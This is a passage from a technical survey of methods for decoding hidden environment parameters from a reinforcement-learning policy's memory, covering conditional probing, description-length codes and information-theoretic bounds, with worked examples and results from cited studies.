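Fixed-environment policies can also behave very differently from policies trained in many environments. Wijmans and colleagues trained blind agents in one house each, with coordinates that stayed the same across episodes. These agents learned the shortest paths and succeeded in every episode in their own house, but in none elsewhere. Agents trained in many houses learned to follow walls. Decoding the layout of a new house from a single-house agent would mostly measure how its memory responds when the agent is lost.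 Feeding it the recorded observations of a competent agent would help, as with the untrained LSTM, though those observations would still differ from the ones in its training.

A closer comparison would use a policy trained with every parameter randomized except the one being tested. For joint mass, a researcher could train one policy with all 61 parameters varying and another with the masses fixed but the damping and center of mass still varying. Both policies would then have to adapt to a body that varies unpredictably.

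### When the state already reveals the parameter

A policy may not need to remember θ if θ's effects are visible in the current observation. *When Does Dynamics Randomization Test Context Inference?* (Smirnov, Ennadir and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent in a grid world with a hidden wind. The wind pushes the agent toward one side, so the agent's position becomes evidence of the wind's direction that the agent can use without memory.

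They measure what remains hidden by predictive headroom, which is how much knowing θ would improve the best possible prediction of the next state s′ for someone who already knows the current state s and action a. In information theory, this is a conditional mutual information:

$$I(\theta; s' \mid s, a) = \mathbb{E}\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(T(\cdot \mid s, a, \theta)\,\|\,\bar T(\cdot \mid s, a)\right)\right]$$

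T is the true transition distribution, and $\bar T$ is its average over the values of θ plausible given s and a. The divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the extra log loss from predicting with $\bar T$ instead of T, and the expectation is over the collected data.

In a corridor of three tiles, the wind direction θ is left or right with equal probability, and the wind moves a passive agent one tile per step unless a wall stops it. The agent starts in the middle, where knowing θ adds 1 bit of information about its next tile. After that step, the agent is at one end and its position reveals the wind direction, so knowing θ adds nothing. The headroom averages 0.1 bits over ten steps. Treating both wind directions as equally likely on every tile would ignore what the position reveals and give 1 bit at every step.

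Smirnov and colleagues make the same comparison in three simulated systems, with 5,000 episodes for each setting. "Resistance" is a grid world where actions fail with a hidden probability, and "Attractor" is a moving point pulled toward one of four hidden corners. The first column of numbers is calculated over a fixed set of states and actions, with all values of θ treated as equally plausible. The second is calculated the same way over the states and actions the agent visited, and the third is the headroom. All three are in nats (1 nat is 1.44 bits).

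| System | Fixed states | Visited states | Headroom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wind | 0.871 | 0.620 | 0.077 |
| Resistance | 0.062 | 0.059 | 0.055 |
| Attractor | 1.006 | 1.006 | 0.109 |

For Wind, the drop from 0.871 to 0.620 is due to where the agent spends its time, for example next to walls that block the drift. The much larger drop to 0.077 is due to the information in the agent's position. For Attractor, this second effect removes 89% of the total.

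Experiments with resets support this explanation. When Smirnov and colleagues moved the agent in Wind to a random position and direction every ten steps, without changing the wind, the headroom rose from 0.078 to 0.411. With a reset every two steps, it reached 0.723. In Attractor, resetting only the position raised it from 0.112 to 0.143, while also setting the velocity to zero raised it to 0.473. Most of the evidence about the hidden corner had apparently built up in the velocity. The resets also change which states the agent visits, so they don't isolate the effect perfectly.

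The study provides limited evidence about decoding because Smirnov and colleagues used only random actions, with no trained policy, fitted no decoders to a network's activations, and measured only predictions one step ahead. Low headroom also has different causes in the two environments. In Wind, the state reveals much of θ, whereas in Resistance, θ makes little difference to the next state, and a single position probably gives little information about how often actions fail. A decoder given only the current state would therefore probably do much better in Wind than in Resistance, even though the headroom is similar.

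### Measuring what memory adds

The practical solution is to test the current observation directly. A researcher fits a decoder to the observation alone, fits another of the same type to the observation and the memory state together, and reports both scores and their difference. The observation should include everything the policy receives at that step, such as the previous action. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, developed the formal version of this method. For a baseline B and a representation R, their measure is

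$$\mathrm{Perf}([B; R]) - \mathrm{Perf}([B; 0])$$

where Perf is the decoder's score and the zeros keep the input the same length. If the score is the negative cross-entropy, the difference estimates the usable information that R adds to B, for the chosen type of decoder.

The more common practice, decoding from R and B separately and subtracting the R² scores, can be misleading. Suppose a robot carries a filled box. It can judge the weight of the box itself from the current image, and it learned the weight of the contents by lifting. θ is the sum of the two weights, which are independent and have equal variance, and the memory holds only the weight of the contents. Decoding θ from the image or the memory alone gives an R² of 0.5, so the difference is 0, as if the memory contributed nothing. Decoding from both together gives 1.0, so conditional probing measures the memory's contribution as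 0.5.

Hewitt and colleagues used conditional probing to address a question that the control tasks for words had left open, which was whether the first layer of ELMo, a language model made of LSTMs, holds more information about parts of speech than the second. Beyond what the word itself reveals, the first layer had seemed to hold 0.20 bits and the second 0.16. With conditional probing, the figures were 0.22 and 0.20, so half of the apparent loss was information already available from the word. A policy's memory may likewise seem to lose information about θ at a later time step only because it no longer duplicates something visible in the current observation.

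A positive difference still doesn't show that the memory contains an estimate of θ. In the example with u and m equal to 1 or 2, suppose the current observation includes the acceleration a and the memory holds only the last push u. The push was chosen independently of the mass, so the memory alone gives an R² of 0. With an MLP, the acceleration alone gives 0.5, and both together give 1.0. The difference in conditional probing is therefore 0.5, although the decoder computed the mass by dividing u by a. Reporting the score for the memory alone would reveal this.

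The difference can also be negative, because a decoder with more inputs has more weights to fit. Suppose the observation alone gives an R² of 0.50, and the researcher adds 128 useless activations to an unpenalized linear decoder trained on 700 examples. The expected error on new data grows by about 22%, and R² falls to roughly 0.39. Choosing the ridge penalty separately for each decoder, on validation environments, prevents most of this loss.

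### Behavior that reveals the parameter

With a trained policy, the current observation can reveal θ because the policy has already adjusted its behavior to θ. In the puck example, the policy makes a test tap and later strikes at 1 m/s on the slippery table or 2 m/s on the rough one. Suppose the arm and puck are in the same position on both tables just before the strike. A decoder given only the observation is then right half the time, and adding the memory raises its accuracy to 100%. During the strike, the observation includes the arm's speed, which reveals the friction. Adding the memory then doesn't improve accuracy, even though the memory's contents may not have changed.

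A difference of zero can therefore mean several things. The policy may never have stored θ, or it may have stored θ and then made it visible through its behavior. It may also rely on the physical state to preserve the information, for instance by continuing to hold a heavy object closer to its body and reading the weight from its posture. Plotting both scores over the course of an episode helps to distinguish these cases. If the memory score is higher at first and the observation score catches up later, the policy probably acted on something it had stored. If θ can be decoded from the observation from the start, a direct physical effect is more likely, such as a heavy robot sinking lower on its legs.

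In a simulator, a researcher can also use the resets of Smirnov and colleagues. After letting the policy run normally, the researcher would return the arm and the puck to a standard position at rest without erasing the memory state or changing the friction. The current observation would then be the same in every environment, so anything the decoder recovers about θ would have to come from memory. Because the sudden jump is unlike anything in the policy's training, the researcher should read the memory state before the policy takes many more steps.

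## Measuring decoding effort with description length

Description length measures, in bits, both how well a decoder predicts and how much effort it took to learn. A final score measures only how well the finished decoder predicts, so it can be the same for two memory states even if the decoder learned to predict friction from 100 environments with one and needed 1,000 with the other. Learning to calculate friction from raw observations, for instance, usually takes more examples than learning to read a stored coefficient.

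### Sending labels in blocks

*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) treats decoding as a transmission problem. A sender has the activations and their labels, and must transmit the labels in as few bits as possible to a receiver who has only the activations. If both have the same trained decoder, a label that the decoder assigns probability p takes −log₂ p bits to send, so the total is the decoder's cross-entropy summed over the examples. But the receiver doesn't start with the trained decoder, so the sender has to transmit that too.

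The online code works without sending the decoder's weights. The sender and receiver agree on an architecture, a random seed and a training procedure, and divide the n examples into blocks that end at t₁ < t₂ < … < t_S = n.

1. The sender transmits the first block with a uniform code, which takes log₂ K bits per label for K classes.
2. Both sides train the same decoder on the labels sent so far.
3. The sender uses this decoder to encode the next block, so its loss on those labels is added to the bill.
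4. Both sides train a new decoder on the longer list of labels, and so on until the last block.

With $w_i$ for the weights after training on the first $t_i$ examples, the length is

$$L_{\text{online}} = t_1 \log_2 K - \sum_{i=1}^{S-1} \log_2 p_{w_i}\left(y_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}} \mid h_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}}\right)$$

In this invented example, friction is either high or low in each of 1,000 environments. Each environment supplies one memory state, and the blocks end at states 100, 200, 400 and 1,000. The description lengths for two policies, A and B, are below.

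| Environments | Decoder trained on | A: loss per label | A: bits | B: loss per label | B: bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | nothing | 1.00 | 100 | 1.00 | 100 |
| 101–200 | 100 | 0.70 | 70 | 0.98 | 98 |
| 201–400 | 200 | 0.60 | 120 | 0.85 | 170 |
| 401–1,000 | 400 | 0.55 | 330 | 0.55 | 330 |
| Total | | | 620 | | 698 |

The final losses are equal. The 78 extra bits for policy B all come from environments 101 to 400, where its decoder was still learning.

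*Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) subtracts n times the final decoder's loss on test data from the code length, to isolate the part due to learning. If that loss is also 0.55 here, the excess is 70 bits for A and 148 for B. Voita and Titov make a similar subtraction but use the final decoder's loss on the transmitted labels. An MLP that has memorized those labels has a loss near zero on them, so this method would attribute almost the whole code length to the model.

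The length also depends on how the data is divided into blocks. Researchers usually choose coarse blocks to save computation, as *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) notes, but this tends to lengthen the code because the decoder is updated less often. Two code lengths are therefore comparable only if they use the same blocks. The order of the examples also affects the length, and Donoway and colleagues recommend using the same order for every comparison or averaging over several orders.

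### Paying for the weights directly

The variational code does send the weights, but only as precisely as necessary. Both sides start from a prior distribution α over the weights. Training produces a second distribution β, which is narrow for weights that must be exact and wide for the others. The length is

$$L_{\text{var}} = \mathrm{KL}(\beta \,\|\, \alpha) + \mathbb{E}_{w \sim \beta}\left[-\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log_2 p_w(y_i \mid h_i)\right]$$

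The first term is the number of bits needed to encode the weights, and the second is the expected loss. Suppose the prior α is a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 for every weight. A weight with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.1 then takes 3.3 bits to encode. If the decoder works just as well with a standard deviation of 0.5, the weight takes 1.2 bits, and a weight that stays at the prior takes none. A large MLP can therefore have a short code if most of its weights stay at the prior.

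Voita and Titov used a prior that favors removing whole units, so training also shows how large a decoder the task needs. The online code is easier to add to an existing study, since it only requires training the usual decoder several times.

### Real tags, random tags and untrained networks

Voita and Titov revisited Hewitt and Liang's part-of-speech experiment, which compares real tags with a control task that assigns each word type a random tag. They used the default MLP with two hidden layers of 1,000 units, whose accuracy had differed little between the two tasks. The training data contained 950,028 words. Each cell lists the real task first, then the control task, with code lengths in thousands of bits.

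| ELMo layer | Accuracy, % | Variational code | Online code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (word embeddings) | 93.7 / 96.3 | 163 / 267 | 173 / 302 |
| 1 | 97.5 / 91.9 | 85 / 470 | 96 / 515 |
| 2 | 97.3 / 89.4 | 103 / 612 | 115 / 717 |

In layer 0, a word has the same vector in every sentence. That is enough to look up a random tag, but not to tell whether "love" is a noun or a verb, so accuracy is higher for the random tags. Their codes are still longer, because the decoder has to learn the random tags one word at a time. Voita and Titov write that the codes for the random tags are at least twice as long, which is true for layers 1 and 2, but in layer 0 they are only 1.6 and 1.7 times as long.

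The variational decoders also differed in size. For layer 1, the decoder for the real tags had 55 and 35 units left in its two hidden layers after training, and the decoder for the random tags had 272 and 260.

They repeated the comparison with ten decoders that had one or two hidden layers of 50 to 1,000 units. In layer 0, accuracy was higher for the random tags in eight of the ten settings, but the real tags always had the shorter code. The code lengths varied more across decoders than their order did. For layer 1, the online code stayed between 87,000 and 96,000 bits for the real tags but ranged from 477,000 to 790,000 for the random ones, where the smallest decoders gave the longest codes. All ten decoders were MLPs, so the experiment doesn't show whether a linear decoder would give the same result.

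Code length also distinguished layers 1 and 2, whose accuracy ranking changed with the random seed. Layer 1 had an accuracy of 97.48% and layer 2 had 97.31% with one seed, but they had 97.38% and 97.48% with another. The code for layer 1 was clearly shorter with all five seeds.

In a second set of experiments, Voita and Titov replaced all of ELMo's weights above the word embeddings with random matrices. The table gives online code lengths, in thousands of bits, for four of their seven tasks. The trained and untrained figures are for layer 1.

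| Task | Accuracy, trained / untrained | Code, embeddings only | Code, trained | Code, untrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 97.8 / 95.7 | 462 | 192 | 294 |
| Type of phrase | 86.4 / 77.6 | 1,149 | 570 | 1,081 |
| Grammatical relation | 94.0 / 90.3 | 175 | 74 | 106 |
| Whether two phrases refer to the same thing | 92.9 / 90.7 | 60 | 51 | 65 |

For parts of speech, an accuracy gap of 2.1 points corresponds to a code that is 53% longer. The trained network was already more accurate on all seven tasks, though, so description length magnified a difference instead of revealing a new one. In one case, layer 2 on the last task in the table, the untrained network had the shorter variational code, at 54,300 bits compared with 56,800 for the trained network.

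Voita and Titov conclude that the untrained network gains less than half as much from a word's context as the trained one does. They compare compression, which is the length of a uniform code divided by the length of the actual code. If the gain is instead measured in bits saved over the embeddings, the untrained network saves 168,000 bits for parts of speech, or 62% of the trained network's 270,000. For the type of phrase, it saves only 12% as many bits as the trained network. Untrained networks can look much better or worse depending on whether a study reports compression ratios or differences in code length.

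### One label per environment

In Voita and Titov's data, every word has its own label, but each environment has only one value of θ. Counting each time step as a new example can therefore make the code far too short.

Suppose a researcher records 50 memory states in each of 1,000 environments. Each state identifies its environment, perhaps because it encodes the joint damping, but contains no information about whether friction is high or low. The researcher shuffles all 50,000 states and divides them into blocks ending at 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.4% and so on up to 100% of the data, as Voita and Titov do. A decoder that recalls the friction class of environments it has already seen, and assigns 50% probability to each class otherwise, needs about 1,440 bits to encode the labels, compared with 50,000 for a uniform code. It therefore achieves a high compression of about 35 even though it can't predict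 friction in any new environment.

With one state per environment, the same decoder needs 1,000 bits for 1,000 labels, so the compression is 1. Keeping all 50 states of an environment in the same block also prevents the decoder from recognizing the environment, but the code then counts every label 50 times. The variational code has a similar problem. Storing 1,000 random binary labels in the weights takes about 1,000 bits, which shortens the total code if it reduces the loss by 50,000 bits but not if it reduces the loss by only 1,000.

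Using one state per environment leaves little data for the first blocks. A decoder with 128 inputs and only a few training environments can assign very low probability to the correct labels, which adds many bits to the code. Regularization helps if the researcher chooses its strength using only the labels already sent. *The Behavioral Rate of Fine-Tuning* (2026) also describes using the untrained predictor for any block where it gives a shorter code. With this change, the online code correctly ordered five artificial label sources that contained between 4 and 512 bits of information. Its estimates were 1.1 to 3.5 times the true values, so the order of two codes is more reliable than their lengths.

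Random labels for environments are as uninformative here as they were for selectivity, because their excess description length is near zero for any decoder. The useful comparisons are again with an untrained network and with the current observation.

### Continuous parameters

The code requires a probability for each label, but a ridge decoder outputs only a number. *The Rediscovery Hypothesis* (2021) therefore restricts the method to categorical labels. One solution is to sort θ into bins, as OpenAI did for the size of the cube. Binning discards detail, and an ordinary classifier treats neighboring bins as unrelated, so it may need more environments to learn the same relationship.

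The other solution is a decoder that predicts a probability density, for example a Gaussian with a mean and a standard deviation σ. The researcher then has to fix the precision δ to which the sender transmits θ. If the errors match the predicted Gaussian and δ is much smaller than σ, the cost per environment is

$$\log_2\frac{\sigma\sqrt{2\pi e}}{\delta}$$

For a mass between 100 and 400 g, sent to the nearest gram, the uniform code takes 8.2 bits. A decoder with σ = 20 g takes 6.4 bits, and halving σ saves exactly one more bit. Sending the mass to the nearest 0.1 g adds 3.3 bits to every code. This leaves the differences between codes unchanged but lowers the first decoder's compression from 1.29 to 1.19, even though its predictions are no worse. For continuous parameters, reporting bits saved per environment is therefore better than reporting compression.

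### Short codes without inference by the policy

A short code shows that a decoder can learn θ quickly from the activations, but it doesn't show that the policy inferred θ. Suppose the memory state holds only the last push u and the acceleration a. An MLP may need more environments to learn to divide u by a than to read a stored mass, but division is a simple function, so the difference in code length may be small. A policy that computed the mass but spread it over many units in a complicated pattern may even give a longer code than one that only kept u and a.

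The length also depends on what the decoder's design makes easy to learn. *In-context learning and Occam's razor* (2024) points out that the online code treats the learning algorithm as known and leaves out its length. This omission is minor for a standard algorithm with a short description. But a researcher who suspects that the memory holds u and a could build a decoder that divides one weighted sum by another. That decoder would learn the mass from very few environments because the researcher had already built the physics into it.

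Trying a few standard decoders is less of a problem. The sender needs only 3 bits to specify which of eight designs gives the shortest code, so a researcher can try all eight and add 3 bits to the shortest code length. The added bits account for the choice among designs but not for knowledge built into any one of them.

Code length may also fail to distinguish networks that differ in other ways. *The Rediscovery Hypothesis* reports that language models with cross-entropies from 1.9 to 2.5 on their own training task had indistinguishable code lengths for phrase types. Using description length does not remove the problem of small samples either. *On the data requirements of probing* (2022) derives limits on how well results carry over to new data, and these limits take the same form for description length as for accuracy.

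### Fixing the loss instead of the data

In *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors*, Whitney, Song and colleagues (2020) object that description length depends on how much data the researcher has. They plot a decoder's loss on new data against the number of training examples. For a dataset of n examples, the final loss is the height of this curve at n, and the length of the online code approximates the area under it from 0 to n. If the curves for two representations cross, their ranking by either measure can depend on n.

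They found such a reversal in the part-of-speech task. Of ELMo's three layers, the word embeddings had the shortest code with 461 examples but the longest with 474,838, when layer 1 had the shortest. Their theoretical example compares two representations. One is a noisy copy of the label, which a decoder can use at once but never perfectly. The other is the raw data, from which a decoder can calculate the label exactly after enough examples. Similarly, if θ is friction, a policy's rough estimate of it could give a shorter code than a complete record of observations when there are 300 environments, but a longer one when there are 30,000.

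Whether a linear or nonlinear decoder has the shorter code can also depend on the number of environments. With the same four blocks, suppose a linear decoder's losses on the last three are 0.62, 0.60 and 0.60, while an MLP's are 0.95, 0.80 and 0.45. The linear decoder's code is shorter after 400 environments, at 282 bits against 355, but the MLP's is shorter after 1,000, at 625 bits against 642.

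Whitney and colleagues propose choosing a target loss ε and measuring how much it takes to reach it. With L(i) for the expected loss after i examples, their two measures are

$$n_\varepsilon = \min\{n : L(n) \le \varepsilon\}, \qquad \mathrm{SDL}_\varepsilon = \sum_{i=1}^{\infty} \max\left(0,\, L(i) - \varepsilon\right)$$

The first, ε sample complexity, is the number of examples needed to reach the target loss. The second, surplus description length, adds up the loss above the target as the decoder learns. With a target of 0.55 in the first example, the surplus is 70 bits for policy A and 148 for B. These equal the excess description lengths because the final loss equals the target. If the loss stays at 0.55, more data wouldn't change these figures, but the online codes would grow to 5,570 and 5,648 bits after 10,000 environments, a difference of only 1.4%.

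If the decoder never reaches the target loss, the measures give only a lower bound. With 461 words and a target loss of 0.1, the result for every layer of ELMo was "more than 461". With the full dataset, the decoder reached the target after 237,967 words on layer 1 and 474,838 on layer 2, but never reached it on the word embeddings.

The result depends on ε, so researchers should justify the value they choose. Whitney and colleagues suggest setting ε to the loss of a large model trained on the raw data, which for θ means the full history of observations and actions. A decoder may never reach this target from a memory state that has lost some of the evidence. That failure is informative, but comparing two such policies would require a second, easier target. Whitney and colleagues acknowledge that the measures also depend on the decoder and how it is trained.

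### Use on reinforcement-learning agents

No study seems to have measured the description length of a fixed environment parameter given a policy's memory state. Work on reinforcement-learning agents has used selectivity instead. For example, *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance* (Lovering, Forde and colleagues, 2022) uses it for an AlphaZero agent that plays the board game Hex. *Minimum Description Length Control* (Moskovitz, Kao and colleagues, 2022) does apply the minimum description length principle to agents, but to train them to find a simple description of what several tasks have in common.

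The closest use of description length is in *State Trace Rationale As Auxiliary Task in Reinforcement Learning* (Nasir, James and colleagues, 2026). Its agents have a transformer memory and solve grid-world tasks with hidden rules. Some also learned to predict a short text about their own situation, including their position, current subgoal and inventory. Nasir and colleagues froze each agent at 40 points in training and calculated online codes for both the vector that feeds the action layers and the encoding of the current observation, which is computed without past observations. The codes used blocks that doubled in size, starting at 0.2% of the data.

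Compression of two variables, the current subgoal and whether the target was visible, rose steadily over training in the agents that predicted the full text, but not in agents trained only on reward. This is weak evidence that the first group inferred more by itself, because its training included the current subgoal as a label. Unlike θ, these variables change within an episode, but they often stay the same for many steps. The paper doesn't specify whether the blocks kept episodes separate, so some of the compression may come from decoders recognizing episodes they had already seen.

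## Information bounds and usable information

Accuracy and code length both depend on the decoder, but mutual information does not. It measures how much the activations h reduce the uncertainty about θ for an observer who makes the best possible use of them:

$$I(\theta; h) = H(\theta) - H(\theta \mid h)$$

H(θ) is the entropy of the parameter before observing h, and H(θ | h) is the average entropy that remains afterward. If friction is high or low with equal probability, H(θ) is 1 bit. The mutual information is then 0 bits if the activations are independent of the friction class and 1 bit if they determine it.

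Pimentel and colleagues argue that decoding should estimate this quantity. A decoder outputs probabilities q(θ | h), while the correct ones are p(θ | h). Its expected cross-entropy on new data is

$$\mathbb{E}[-\log_2 q(\theta \mid h)] = H(\theta \mid h) + \mathbb{E}\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(p(\cdot \mid h)\,\|\,q(\cdot \mid h)\right)\right]$$

The last term is the cost of the decoder's errors and is never negative, so

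$$I(\theta; h) \ge H(\theta) - \text{cross-entropy}$$

Every decoder gives a valid lower bound, and the decoder with the lowest cross-entropy gives the tightest one. Pimentel and colleagues therefore prefer the best-performing decoder, however complex it is.

The cross-entropy has to be measured on held-out environments, because a decoder that memorized its training labels would make even useless activations look informative. H(θ) is easier to obtain than the entropy of grammatical labels, because the researcher chose the distribution of θ, whereas linguists have to estimate label entropy from text.

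### What an unlimited decoder recovers

A policy computes its activations from past observations and actions, so information about θ has no other way in. The data-processing inequality makes this precise:

$$I(\theta; h_t) \le I(\theta; o_1, a_1, \dots, a_{t-1}, o_t)$$

The two sides are equal if h retains everything in the history that bears on θ. Pimentel and colleagues think this is the normal case for language models. If BERT gives every sentence different activations, one can in principle recover the sentence from its activations, so they contain exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence does. A perfect decoder would therefore measure a property of language rather than of BERT. *Before the Choice* (2026) likewise accepts that a language model's hidden states add no information to the complete input, and examines how the model organizes and uses the information in that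 input.

For policies, the argument depends on the architecture. An LSTM with 128 units carries 256 numbers from step to step, or 8,192 bits at 32-bit precision. If each step brings 20 new numbers of the same precision, the memory can't hold even 13 steps exactly, so it has to discard some information, and training influences which. θ needs only a few bits and would easily fit, but nothing guarantees that the network keeps it.

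Suppose θ has a Gaussian prior with variance 1 and each observation is θ plus noise of variance 4, as in the earlier example of posterior means. After n observations, the history contains ½ log₂(1 + n/4) bits about θ. The table compares what a perfect decoder could recover from different memories after 16 observations.

| Contents of the memory | Information about θ, bits | Highest R² |
|---|---|---|
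| Latest observation | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| Running sum that halves at every step | 0.40 | 0.43 |
| Average of all 16 observations | 1.16 | 0.80 |
| All 16 observations, stored separately | 1.16 | 0.80 |

The first three rows show possible recurrent memories. A perfect decoder would perform differently on them because it can't recover information the network has lost. The running sum never contains more information than three fresh observations would, however long the episode lasts.

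The last row corresponds to the complete context of a transformer, which stores activations for every token. Unless the network's input layers remove detail, a perfect decoder can reconstruct all the observations from this context, even if the transformer is untrained. The result of 1.16 bits therefore measures how identifiable θ is from the episode, not whether the policy inferred it. Two transformer policies could still get different results if one explores in a way that reveals more about θ, but that difference would already be present in their observations.

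Decoding only the newest token doesn't necessarily avoid this problem. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) proves that for almost all weights of a standard decoder-only transformer, different prompts produce different activations at the last token, so in principle that one vector identifies the entire prompt. The proof covers prompts made of discrete tokens, but a robot's observations are continuous. A continuous function can't compress many continuous quantities into fewer without giving some different inputs the same output, so one vector can't distinguish all histories once they are long enough. Even when two vectors differ, the difference may be too small for a real decoder to use.

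### Small memories that keep the evidence

The third and fourth rows of the table have the same mutual information, although only the average combines the evidence. In *When sufficiency is insufficient*, Kalburge and Lengyel (2025) use the term "readout fallacy" for concluding that a network performs Bayesian inference because a decoder can compute the posterior from its activations. They propose also testing whether a strong decoder can recover the belief but not the raw inputs, as should happen if the network has replaced the evidence with a belief.

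Kalburge and Lengyel trained recurrent networks with only 13 units to track a randomly moving quantity from 40 noisy measurements. The noise level stayed fixed within a trial and wasn't part of the input, much like an environment parameter. They then tested whether nonlinear decoders could recover the ideal posterior for the moving quantity and individual measurements up to seven steps old. For comparison, they used an ideal filter, which stores only the posterior, and a buffer, which holds the 13 most recent measurements.

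The networks tracked the quantity accurately. They lost some information about older measurements, but far less than the ideal filter did. The posterior was harder to decode from the networks than from either the filter or the buffer. Networks with five units showed the same pattern, so a tight bottleneck doesn't force a network to store a clean estimate.

These networks only had to output a single best guess, so storing its uncertainty would have helped little. This may explain part of the poor result for the posterior. A network can also hold both the measurements and an estimate, so recovering the measurements doesn't rule out an estimate. Kalburge and Lengyel account for this with a weaker criterion, which requires that a linear decoder can read the posterior, whatever else the network retains. They found little evidence that the networks met this criterion in the tracking task.

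### Bits from published accuracies

When a paper reports accuracy but no cross-entropy, the accuracy still gives a lower bound. Suppose a decoder is right in a fraction a of cases, and the researcher replaces its stated confidence with a every time. The cross-entropy is then

$$H_b(a) = -a\log_2 a - (1-a)\log_2(1-a)$$

and for two equally likely classes the mutual information is at least 1 − H_b(a).

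This applies to OpenAI's four robot-hand policies, because the threshold that separates small from large blocks lies in the middle of the size range.

| Policy | Decoding accuracy | Minimum information, bits |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.68 | 0.10 |
| Medium | 0.75 | 0.19 |
| Large | 0.79 | 0.26 |
| XL | 0.83 | 0.34 |

A value of 1 bit would mean that the memory always reveals which half of the range the block's size is in. Changing the XL accuracy by one standard error gives 0.31 or 0.38 bits. If the block's mass was sampled uniformly, an accuracy of 60% gives a bound slightly below zero, which is expected because a constant guess would be more accurate.

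Bounds from accuracy can be very loose. If a memory determines the class in half the environments and contains nothing about it in the rest, the best decoder has an accuracy of 0.75, which guarantees only 0.19 bits. The true value is 0.5 bits, and the decoder's cross-entropy would give this value if the decoder assigned the correct class a probability of 1 in the first half and 0.5 in the second.

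Two lower bounds can also be in a different order from the true values. When Pimentel and colleagues decoded parts of speech in Turkish, the cross-entropy was 0.36 bits with BERT's activations and 0.23 bits with fastText, which gives each word the same vector in every sentence. They argue that BERT's activations contain at least as much information as the fixed vectors, yet their estimate for BERT was lower in six of eleven languages. They attribute this to limited training data. The Small robot-hand policy could likewise contain more information about size than the XL policy, in a form that the decoder didn't learn to use.

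### The entropy of a decoder's output

Akkaya and colleagues report an "information gain" of 0.9 bits for the cube's size, which is how far the entropy of the decoder's output falls from 3 bits. This gain is not a lower bound of this kind, because it is calculated from that entropy instead of the cross-entropy. The two are equal on average if the decoder is calibrated, but otherwise either can be larger.

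Suppose a decoder always gives one bin a probability of 0.65 and each of the other seven 0.05. Its output entropy is 1.92 bits, so the apparent gain is 1.08 bits no matter how often the favored bin is correct.

| Favored bin is correct | Apparent gain, bits | Cross-entropy, bits | Actual lower bound, bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% of the time | 1.08 | 0.99 | 2.01 |
| 65% | 1.08 | 1.92 | 1.08 |
| 40% | 1.08 | 2.84 | 0.16 |
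| 30% | 1.08 | 3.21 | −0.21 |

A researcher can reverse some of the reduction in the bound caused by overconfidence by recalibrating the decoder on separate environments. In the 40% case, lowering the stated confidence from 0.65 to 0.40 raises the bound from 0.16 to 0.34 bits. For the robot hand, the researcher would have to recalibrate separately at each time step, because a decoder calibrated at 4.8 seconds may be overconfident at one second.

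### Information for a limited observer

Mutual information can't distinguish a stored estimate from evidence that still has to be processed, because it assumes an observer with unlimited computing power. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020) illustrate this in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* with encrypted messages intercepted from an enemy. The messages have high mutual information with the enemy's plans, but they are useless to a reader who can't decrypt them.

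Their solution is to restrict the observer to a stated family V of predictors. Each predictor f turns activations into a probability distribution over θ. The usable information, or V-information, is

$$I_V(h \to \theta) = \inf_{f \in V}\mathbb{E}\left[-\log f[\varnothing](\theta)\right] - \inf_{f \in V}\mathbb{E}\left[-\log f[h](\theta)\right]$$

where ∅ means that the predictor receives no activations. The formula subtracts the best loss that the family can achieve with the activations from its best loss without them. V must include predictors that ignore h, so the result can't be negative. If V contains every possible predictor, usable information equals mutual information. If V contains linear functions that predict the mean of a Gaussian with a fixed variance of ½, it equals R² times the variance of θ, in nats. The R² of a linear decoder is therefore usable information in different units.

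Suppose a vehicle's motor may be wired backward, with θ = +1 if the wiring is correct and θ = −1 if it is reversed, each with equal probability. The policy tries a random command u of +1 or −1 and observes the resulting movement v = θu. Since θ = uv, u and v together determine the wiring, but neither gives any information about it alone, and no weighted sum of them is correlated with θ.

| Memory contains | Linear family, bits | MLP family, bits | Mutual information, bits |
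|---|---|---|---|
| u and v | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| u, v and uv | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Multiplying u by v raises the linear usable information from 0 to 1 bit without adding any evidence. The data-processing inequality rules out such an increase for mutual information, but usable information doesn't obey it. Xu and colleagues regard this as an advantage, because a network's layers often turn inputs into features that a simple predictor can use.

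If linear usable information about θ rises between two layers and no new input enters in between, the network's computation must have caused the rise. The rise may still not be a result of training, because a layer with enough random ReLU units would also make uv linearly decodable, so a comparison with an untrained network is still necessary. *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) refines that comparison with control networks that keep one property of the trained weights and randomize the rest. For an LSTM, a researcher could keep the trained forget gates and randomize the other weights to separate the effect of a longer memory from training's other effects.

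Xu and colleagues also prove limits on the error of an estimate of usable information, but these are loose at the sample sizes in this literature. For a linear family, with activations and target scaled to a length of at most 1, the error with 700 environments is below about 1.3 nats with 95% confidence. The usable information itself can't exceed 0.5 nats in that case, so the loss in held-out environments is a much better guide.

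### Choosing the family

Linear decoders and MLPs are two choices of V. Each measures only the information that its family can extract from a memory state, so the choice should depend on the question. To find out whether a recurrent policy has lost evidence about friction, a researcher can train the same large network on the memory state and on the full history and compare the losses. To find out whether a weighted sum is enough to recover friction, the researcher has to use a linear family. Neither family shows whether the policy uses the information about friction. *Use and usability* (Lange, Richmond and colleagues, 2026), a review that also covers neuroscience and philosophy, separates the claims that a representation carries information, that it carries the information in a usable format, and that it is used downstream.

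*Information Routing in Atomistic Foundation Models* (2026) shows how different the results from linear and nonlinear decoders can be. It studies networks that predict properties of materials from their atoms. The experiment subtracted from the activations everything that a linear model could predict from the chemical composition, then tried to decode average atomic mass, which depends only on composition. Ridge regression got an R² of about −0.003, while boosted decision trees got 0.68 to 0.95. The paper calls the second result inflation and recommends linear decoders. But the subtraction guarantees that a linear decoder will fail, and the trees succeeded because the activations still contained nonlinear traces of the composition. If someone removes a linear estimate of θ from a policy's memory in the same way, a linear score of zero doesn't show that the information is gone.

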